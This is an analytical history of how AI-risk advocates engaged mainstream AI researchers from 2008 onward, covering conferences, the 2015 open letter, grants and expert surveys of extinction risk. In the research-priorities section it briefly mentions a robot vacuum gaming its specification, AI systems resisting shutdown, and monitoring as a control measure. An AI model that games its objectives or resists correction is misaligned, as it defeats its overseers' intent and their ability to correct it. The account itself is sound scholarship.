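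The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, took up the subject without the advocates. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. According to its published terms of reference, the panel would report on the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. None came from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

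In February 2009, 19 of the members met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, accepted the comparison only in part. The biologists had faced urgent decisions about a new technique, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

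The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members still favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex programs, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The subgroup on long-term concerns also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in their interim report. The only writers they named were Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, which suggests that they saw the concern mainly as a popular one.

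Horvitz, Selman and six other members were due to present the findings at a major international AI conference in July 2009, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009). Ten days after that session, *The New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the Stanford programme of that name to the panel. The programme's topics included loss of control.

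Pueyo objects to the panel on political grounds. He quotes the study's statement that AI researchers should take a leading role in the moral and legal issues "and not leave it to others!" He considers this technocratic, an attempt by technical experts to manage a question that concerns everyone.

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) brought advocates and AI researchers together at its four-day Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. The conference began with philosophers discussing the unity of consciousness, and went on to intelligence in groups, animals and machines. According to the programme, the third day was about the future of machine intelligence. Bostrom spoke on the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky on why Friendly AI is "not that simple". The other speakers that day included Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, Moshe Looks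 of Google, and Demis Hassabis, who spoke on building AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. The programme listed Hassabis under University College London, although he had co-founded DeepMind the year before.

The last day was a workshop on Bostrom's unfinished book about the intelligence explosion. Participants had to read about 125 pages in advance. The book came out three and a half years later as *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom had time to act on their criticisms.

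FHI returned to the subject in December 2012, when it hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual AGI conference, together with a two-day meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller recalls that AGI researchers themselves had proposed linking the two events, and that the vast majority of the roughly 150 participants at the main conference attended both. These participants wanted to build AGI, and Yudkowsky had said the Institute needed to reach such people, but they worked outside mainstream AI.

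The organisers also brought in outsiders such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who gave a keynote on how societies maintain trust. They had asked for papers on impacts of all kinds, but most submissions focused on risks, and Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the resulting journal issue. One contributor, Kornai, was more hopeful than most of the advocates. He argued that a machine with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand what is moral, though this is reassuring only if the machine would also act on that understanding.

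| Event | Organiser | Audience | Doubters | Framing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Summits, 2006–2012 | Singularity Institute | About 1,000 by 2011 | Many speakers did not endorse the Institute's mission | Future technology in general | Publicity and supporters |
| AAAI panel, 2008–2009 | AAAI | 25 panel members, mostly AI researchers | The panel as a whole | Public fears, near-term problems, law and ethics | Interim report |
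| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | FHI | Experts and students from several fields | AI researchers with other interests | Intelligence of every kind | A poll and comments on Bostrom's draft |
| AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, 2012 | FHI, with AGI researchers | About 150 | Kornai, and critics of AI forecasts | Impacts and risks of AGI | A poll and a journal issue |

None of these events shows that leading AI researchers shared the advocates' concern. Summit speakers did not need to have a view on AI risk, and the AAAI panel had no advocates among its members. The Oxford meetings brought advocates together with researchers, but these were mostly philosophers and people working on AGI.

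### Cambridge's name before its research

CSER attracted attention in November 2012, almost three years before its first postdoctoral researchers arrived. A *Huffington Post* headline that month, which Pueyo cites, called it a "proposed research group" that "wants to examine evil computers". Early in 2013 the centre applied jointly with FHI for a large grant, but it still had no major funding. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* still gave no budget for CSER because the organisation was so new.

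The centre was useful to the advocates even before anyone had done research there, because joining its advisory board took little time and gave prominent people a respectable way to support the subject. By May 2014 the board included Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell (University of Cambridge, 2014). SpaceX founder Elon Musk, cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and roboticist Murray Shanahan were also advisers by January 2015.

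Martin Rees was already famous, so it is hard to tell how much of the attention came from his name and how much from the university's. Tallinn was paying, so the attention did not show that Cambridge had committed money. By the measures of credibility, CSER in 2013 had prominent backers but hardly any research posts.

### The 2014 article and Stuart Russell

In April 2014 three of CSER's advisers, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, wrote a newspaper article with the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they argued that dismissing machines that surpass people as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. They repeated Good's argument about self-improvement and said that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. They wrote that AI's effects depend in the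 short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They said people were treating AI roughly as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and we had just told them to call when they got here.

The article says that little serious research was being done outside CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. At the time, CSER had no postdoctoral researchers and FLI had not yet held its launch event. The biographical note in *The Independent* lists the four men's university posts and honours but leaves out that three of them advised CSER and that Tegmark was a founder of FLI. As a result, readers could easily have taken the article for the judgement of outsiders.

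Hawking's name was in the headline, but Russell's mattered more to AI researchers because he was the only one of the four who worked in their field. He had co-written its standard textbook, so critics could not easily say he knew little about AI, as they could of the physicists. Russell had not served on the AAAI panel. In February 2014 he discussed the problem with GiveWell. According to its summary, he worried that nobody knew how to write a utility function, a numerical score of how good each outcome is, that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable choice. He also worried that training the machine with rewards might not avoid the problem, because someone must still define what earns a reward.

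Over the next two years Russell helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, spoke there on the long-term future of AI, helped draft the research priorities and defended the resulting campaign in print. The textbook had discussed Friendly AI since 2009, so he was already interested in the subject before 2014. It is unclear how much the advocates influenced his decision to campaign.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

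FLI held its first conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the scientific organising committee, including Russell, Peter Norvig, all three founders of DeepMind and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Tegmark was the only member who helped run one of the four advocacy organisations. AI researchers reading the list would have seen mainly colleagues' names. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support.

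Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that roughly 70 researchers attended, while the caption of the group photograph lists 79 people. About 20 of them worked for or had helped to found one of the four organisations, and five had served on the AAAI panel. The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also show that the guests came from well beyond AI. Google sent its general counsel, Kent Walker, as well as researchers such as Ilya Sutskever. Other guests included economists, a Harvard moral psychologist, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and a member of GiveWell's staff.

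The organisers put the most contentious subject, a possible intelligence explosion, late in the programme. The first day began with overview talks and then covered the economy. The second morning was about how and when people might create human-level AI, and speakers were to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics for later. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke that afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and the panel included Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Both full days had more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach.

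No journalists attended, and nobody could share another participant's statements without permission, so researchers could take the subject seriously without worrying about being quoted in the press. As a result, there is also no public record of who objected to what. According to *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, FLI's Anthony Aguirre later remembered the mood as positive and collegial, though his role as an organiser probably made his recollection more favourable.

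Some participants did agree to publish their slides. Selman's, in *Intelligence Explosion*, are especially useful because he had co-chaired the AAAI panel. He recalled that in 2008 and 2009 warnings about AI had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. His main explanation was that machines were beginning to see and hear after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, which was now possible. He also cited deep learning, much greater computing power and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

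In his explanation, Selman did not mention the Summit, *Superintelligence* or any other work by the advocates. But this is one person's account, mainly of why researchers expected faster progress, and the advocates may still have influenced what researchers worried about once they expected it. Selman added that there was no consensus on what to do. The biologists at Asilomar had been able to physically contain their experiments and ban some of them, but he thought restricting a technology such as face recognition would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors them.

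### The letter and its research priorities

FLI published the open letter within a week of the conference. On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories. The letter, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and optimistic. It recommends research to ensure that increasingly capable AI is robust and beneficial, and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

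Much of one passage in the letter comes from the 2014 article. Hawking and his co-authors had written that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, and that AI might help to eradicate war, disease and poverty. The letter repeats this almost word for word but leaves out war. The article then warned that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter only calls for avoiding "potential pitfalls". Tegmark, the contact for questions about the letter, had co-written the article, so he knew the stronger wording.

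The letter came with a longer document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, and the people who commented on the text included Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis and Muehlhauser. It begins with short-term questions about jobs, the law and autonomous weapons, then divides technical research into four parts:

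- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation.
- Control: allowing people to correct a system after it has started to operate.

The document illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. This meets its specification, but the specification should have required a clean floor.

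The second half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, where mistakes like the vacuum cleaner's would do far more harm. Under "control", Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss Yudkowsky's problem of the shutdown button. They cite MIRI's research and recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off. The document therefore describes the advocates' main concerns in the same terms as the problems of household robots.

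"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the 2015 open letter, argued that few people would say with great confidence that the probability of superintelligence was negligible. It recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of energy from atoms as "moonshine". It argued that a modest investment in research made sense even for readers who did not expect superintelligence, just as people buy home insurance without expecting a fire. This argument supports a small research programme but does not show how large it should become.

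They used the AAAI report less carefully. They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but replaced its scepticism about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" with an ellipsis. The quotation appears in the section on control, where the missing words were most relevant. They also left out the suggestion that scientists should reassure the public. Horvitz and Selman, who wrote the report, had both commented on the document, but other readers would have thought the panel closer to the advocates than it was.

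### What a signature meant

The letter's signatories included three leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, none of whom is in the conference photograph. At least eight of the AAAI panel's 25 members signed, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The early names are better evidence of support among AI researchers than the total, because people from outside AI could sign too.

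People who worried about self-driving cars and people who worried about extinction could both sign the letter because "robust and beneficial" describes what any engineer wants from a product. The phrase did not commit them to a view about which danger was greater or how soon it might arrive.

Statements by some signatories soon afterwards confirm how much they differed. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm the press, and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". His own example of a problem was a mortgage company's program that might break privacy law. He thought "a few people" should study runaway AI, much as theoretical physicists might study a cosmic disaster. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

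Two months later, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* quoted three more signatories. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. LeCun stressed how difficult human-level AI would be to build. Bengio said his colleagues were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". His signature in 2015 was not evidence that he believed in catastrophic risks from superintelligent agents, though he co-wrote a paper on them a decade later.

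Critics can therefore object that FLI won agreement by keeping the letter vague. If people can sign a letter whether or not they accept a claim, their signatures are not evidence for the claim, but others may cite them as if they were. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, described the conference as a sign of AI risk concerns "going mainstream", while Selman was playing down the same concerns. The *Popular Science* reporter at first presented the letter as having little to do with superintelligence. After Musk announced a donation to FLI a few days later, the reporter added a note admitting to underplaying the institute's interest in the subject.

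GiveWell, which had sent someone to the conference, was also unsure how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. If they did, GiveWell thought this was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, none had said so publicly, as far as GiveWell knew, which suggested that people well placed to examine the question were not engaging with it. GiveWell saw this too as a reason to prepare.

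The first half of that reply is sound. The second half shows at most that the experts had not checked the danger, which may still be small. If both readings of a signature count in favour of concern, the signatures cannot help decide whether the concern is justified. GiveWell also had other grounds, as it had contacted senior computer scientists to look for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk and found those it came across largely unconvincing.

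A better defence is that the letter recommended research, which people can support for different reasons. Methods that stop a vacuum cleaner from cheating may also help with more capable machines. The accompanying document also discussed superintelligence openly, so FLI had not hidden the subject from anyone who read it. On this view, the agreement was real but narrow. By 2015, prominent AI researchers were willing to sign a call for safety research alongside Yudkowsky, which is hard to imagine the 2009 AAAI panel doing.

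The mild wording did not satisfy everyone. Robert Atkinson, president of the think-tank ITIF, called the movement "Luddite-induced paranoia". In December 2015 Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered a report by Atkinson in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that experts on a panel he had chaired that summer had testified differently.

### The grants

Musk donated $10 million for FLI to distribute as research grants. By GiveWell's figures, MIRI and FHI each had about $1 million a year, so the donation equalled about five years of their combined spending. FLI asked for proposals on the four technical headings and on law, economics, AI policy and summer schools for graduate students. It received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* records that the first grants programme allocated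 $7 million to AI safety research in 2015.

Applying for a grant is better evidence of commitment than signing the letter, because an application takes work to write and the applicant offers to spend months or years on the subject. But researchers need money, and the call for applications was as broad as the letter, so an economist who wanted to forecast the labour market could apply without any interest in superintelligence. The applications show that hundreds of researchers were willing to present their work as making AI safe or beneficial once a donor would pay for it.

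## What AI researchers said when asked

Researchers could sign FLI's letter or apply for its grants without saying how likely they thought a catastrophe was. They addressed that question more directly in surveys and interviews.

AI researchers had been asked about this risk before the advocates began their campaign. In 1972 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Concern among AI researchers in later surveys is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the advocates caused it.

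### Kruel's letters

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who posted as XiXiDu, began emailing AI researchers to ask what they thought of AI risk. He told them that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position, and would publish their answers on a community blog. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that collects and runs surveys about AI, reports that 37 experts took part. They included the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

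Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty people gave a full set of dates, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2035. He also asked how likely it was that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction. By "badly done" he meant an AGI that could modify itself and nobody had proved safe.

Most of those who addressed extinction found it implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Peter Gacs put the probability near 1 per cent. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction happening if a military built AI into a doomsday device and an opponent called its bluff. Michael Dyer was far more pessimistic, writing that "loss of human dominance is a foregone conclusion" and that people would survive only "if our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

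Kruel asked what would happen if somebody built such a machine, so a researcher who thought nobody ever would could still have given a high number. By answering zero, Hayes therefore rejected the advocates' argument more completely than if he had only predicted that such a machine was far off. Other replies are harder to interpret, such as Paul Cohen's "From where I sit today, near zero", which may have been partly a judgement about timing.

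Some LessWrong readers worried the letters would do harm. One approved of asking outsiders for their views but complained that Kruel wrote "in a style that looks crankish" and did not understand the Singularity Institute's claims. This reader thought a list of absurd-sounding claims, without the arguments connecting them, would prejudice researchers against the subject. The reader had also heard that the Institute was quietly approaching some of the more influential research groups itself.

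Kruel replied that he had asked for feedback before writing to anyone and kept improving his questions. He had emailed the Institute several times for advice on answering researchers, and Muehlhauser had listed the project among useful things volunteers could do. He had never claimed to represent the Institute. He argued that nobody could ask many researchers about this subject without sounding "a bit wacky". He could have told the researchers to read Yudkowsky's essays first, but they had no reason to think Yudkowsky knew something they did not.

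The wording of the questions partly supports the complaint. The phrase "not provably non-dangerous" presupposes the Institute's view that a safe AI needs a proof of safety, an idea most of the researchers had probably never met. Still, dozens of them answered an unusual letter from a stranger. The interviews are good evidence that established academics would discuss the risk in public under their own names, though many did so to dismiss it. They don't reliably show what the field as a whole thought, because Kruel chose whom to write to and the recipients chose whether to reply.

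### The 2011 conference poll

FHI polled attendees at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011 and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41 per cent. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150. Two respondents thought it would never arrive.

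Views about the consequences clustered at the extremes. Many respondents individually gave a lot of weight to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, as the advocates tended to do.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt", because the poll was informal, the respondents were self-selected, and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. Only eight of the 35 worked in AI and robotics, and another eight in computer science and engineering. On average, respondents said they had already given the subject almost as much attention as a minor research topic. In *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, AI Impacts judged that people who attend a conference on the effects of AI probably expect AI sooner than equally expert people who don't.

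Respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* that February. The median answer was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. One question is weak evidence, but people who were only mildly confident about an event a month away could hardly have known much about 2050.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

To reach people beyond their own conferences, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They sent it to about 549 people and received 170 answers.

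They wanted to avoid any term that would associate the questionnaire with a particular group or opinion, such as "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" or "cognitive system". They also avoided "human-level intelligence", because people object that nobody can say what it means. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. Respondents gave dates for HLMI and, assuming it would exist at some point, divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

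The questionnaire was less neutral than this suggests. Its title was "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and the term "existential catastrophe" came from the advocates' own writing. The invitation to the most-cited researchers said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so even recipients who had never heard of Bostrom could guess his views.

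| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of "on balance bad" | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
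| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed about when HLMI would arrive but differed widely about whether it would end in disaster. The best-known result is that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, which is the sum of the last two figures in the bottom row.

That result depends heavily on who answered. Müller had organised the 2011 conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the AGI conferences and hosted the other. People who had attended these events gave 115 of the 170 answers. They knew who was asking, and 49 per cent of the 2011 conference group and 65 per cent of the AGI group replied, compared with 10 per cent of the Greek association and 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. The AGI group had also chosen to work on general AI when most AI researchers did not.

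The published numbers are enough to recalculate the result for the two technical groups alone. The 26 Greek researchers gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 6 per cent, and the 29 most-cited authors gave it 8 per cent. The average weighted by the number of answers is (26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 55, or about 7 per cent. Adding the 13 per cent that both groups gave to "on balance bad" makes the chance of a poor outcome about one in five instead of one in three. Another method keeps all four groups but weights each by the number of people invited, so that a higher response rate does not give a group more weight. This gives about 12 per cent for "extremely bad". The figure for "extremely bad" can therefore be 7, 12 or 18 per cent, depending on which groups are included and how they are weighted.

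The lower figure, 7 per cent, is a better guide to opinion in mainstream AI, but it rests on answers from 55 people out of about 350. The technical groups may still be wrong, because expertise in building AI does not obviously make someone a good judge of its effects on humanity, and the philosophers may have thought about those effects for longer. Even 7 per cent is a high probability for an existential catastrophe.

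Enthusiasm for AI does not explain the whole difference between the groups. Müller and Bostrom describe the people at the 2011 conference as mostly theorists who were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Yet those who answered put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 18 per cent on average. This may be because the firmest sceptics did not answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the conference, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire" and said that even formulating one was a waste of time.

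To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the 2011 conference and 17 from the most-cited list, and urged them by personal email to reply. Only three did, and they did not expect HLMI to come especially late. Müller and Bostrom therefore found no support for the worry that sceptics were missing from the survey, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The check compared only the dates for HLMI, so it could not show whether people who had ignored the survey were less afraid of HLMI's consequences.

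The AGI researchers also differed sharply from the field's most-cited authors on which approaches might contribute most to HLMI. In the AGI group, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, the possibility on which Chalmers had based his case for human-level AI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to measure opinion, not to produce reliable forecasts. They still concluded that the experts' answers were "reason enough" to study the effects of superintelligence. They also made a weaker argument, which does not depend on the survey, that nobody had given a compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent machines would be good for people.

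The figures soon entered public debate. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* opened with expert opinion, using only the replies from the most-cited authors. That avoided the problem with the conference groups, but "the world's top-cited living AI scientists" sounds like more people than the 29 who had replied.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

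Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's book relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows who replied:

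- In the next 10 years: none.
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent.
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent.
- Never: 25 per cent.

Etzioni published these results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted the 92.5 per cent who chose the last two answers as not seeing a threat, because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

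In November the magazine published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", and then found his answer used as evidence that he was not worried. Most people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. Bostrom was worried, although he thought the typical dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

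They were right on the main point, because an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive does not measure how likely it is to cause harm. But they used Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey selectively. They reported that more than half of its most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This combines the two worst categories, although only the second is an existential catastrophe, and they did not mention how few people had replied. Etzioni also had more answers from senior AI researchers than Müller and Bostrom did. A quarter of his respondents said that superintelligence would never arrive, which the reply did not discuss.

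The magazine described Dafoe as an assistant professor at Yale. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which mentioned this when it announced the article. FHI added that a longer analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the results of the two surveys to be similar. That is plausible for the dates, but the surveys had no results on the danger that could be compared.

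In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still disagreed about many of the details. Whatever the fellows themselves believed, by 2016 the argument was important enough for a prominent critic to test it with a survey and for a leading AI researcher to rebut the result.

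### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016. Her team wrote to everyone it could find who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. Gates (2022) said in a talk at Stanford that the first survey received 352 replies and that the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

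The team repeated the survey in 2022, when 738 researchers answered, and in October 2023, when 2,778 did. The increase in 2023 came mainly from widening the sample from two publication venues to six. Many of the questions stayed almost the same, so these surveys are easier to compare with one another than with any earlier ones.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
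| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 29 most-cited AI authors | "Extremely bad", assuming HLMI exists | Mean 8% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | "Extremely bad", from a stricter kind of HLMI | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 authors from six venues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The drop from the first survey's overall figure of 18 per cent to the 2016 figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern fell sharply. Müller and Bostrom reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while Grace's team usually reports medians. The gap between the two can be large. In the last row, which comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean was more than three times the median for the same question and the same people. When means are compared with means, concern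 among technical researchers seems to have roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, but even that is uncertain because the questions and samples changed.

The definition of HLMI also changed. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Grace's team asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher standard. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a median date of 2047 for an even chance of this, 13 years earlier than respondents had said a year before. Small changes of wording can shift the median even more. In the same survey, asking about the full automation of labour instead of HLMI moved it by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

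Estimates of extinction risk have been steadier. In 2023, researchers answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. Grace and colleagues reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Many published AI researchers now held this view, not only a few outsiders, though the median respondent still thought such an outcome unlikely.

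Critics raised the same objection Dreyfus had made ten years earlier. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, had read the questions and decided not to take part because of how they framed the subject. Only 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 answered, so the survey could have missed many others with similar views.

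In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace argued that selection bias was unlikely to explain the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents to attract people with no special interest in risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, a figure that activists rushing to take part could not have produced.

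How respondents are selected can strongly affect the results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey. The audience answered a slightly different question more than two years later, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend. Self-selection may also have affected the answers from Müller and Bostrom's conference groups.

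### Having heard of the argument

Grace's best evidence makes it harder to credit the advocates. If researchers who could barely remember discussing the subject gave the same median as everyone else, they had probably not reached 5 per cent by reading *Superintelligence*. They may have absorbed the idea from colleagues or the news, worked it out for themselves in the few minutes the survey allowed, or chosen a small round number for something they thought improbable. The last possibility is a known weakness of such questions, because people who seldom think in probabilities may say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller.

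There is also some direct evidence of how many researchers had heard of these ideas, whether or not they agreed with them. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, sent unsolicited emails to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and interviewed those who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each. The method resembled Kruel's, but Gates had a university address. Six years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", about 76 per cent of those interviewed had heard of "AI safety". Only 39 per cent had heard of "AI alignment", the problem of making a system's goals match what people want, which MIRI and FHI considered central to the field. Gates added that those who recognised the second term could not necessarily define it.

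Support for research is also more widespread than belief in a catastrophe. Respondents to the 2023 survey broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority than it was getting. More than half thought that six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, warranted substantial or extreme concern. Someone could want more safety research for any of these reasons and still give extinction a probability close to zero. FLI's open letter had relied on the same kind of agreement.

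The AI Impacts survey series began in 2016, after the conferences, the book and the open letter. No earlier survey used the same questions and sample, so the series cannot show whether any of these changed researchers' minds.

### The newest surveys

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. More recent inquiries ask different people different questions.

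*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts from many countries who took part in a Delphi study in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others said. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these estimates are not directly comparable to a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A large cyberattack could do that much financial damage without threatening humanity's survival. The result is better evidence that experts expect serious harm soon than that they accept the advocates' original argument.

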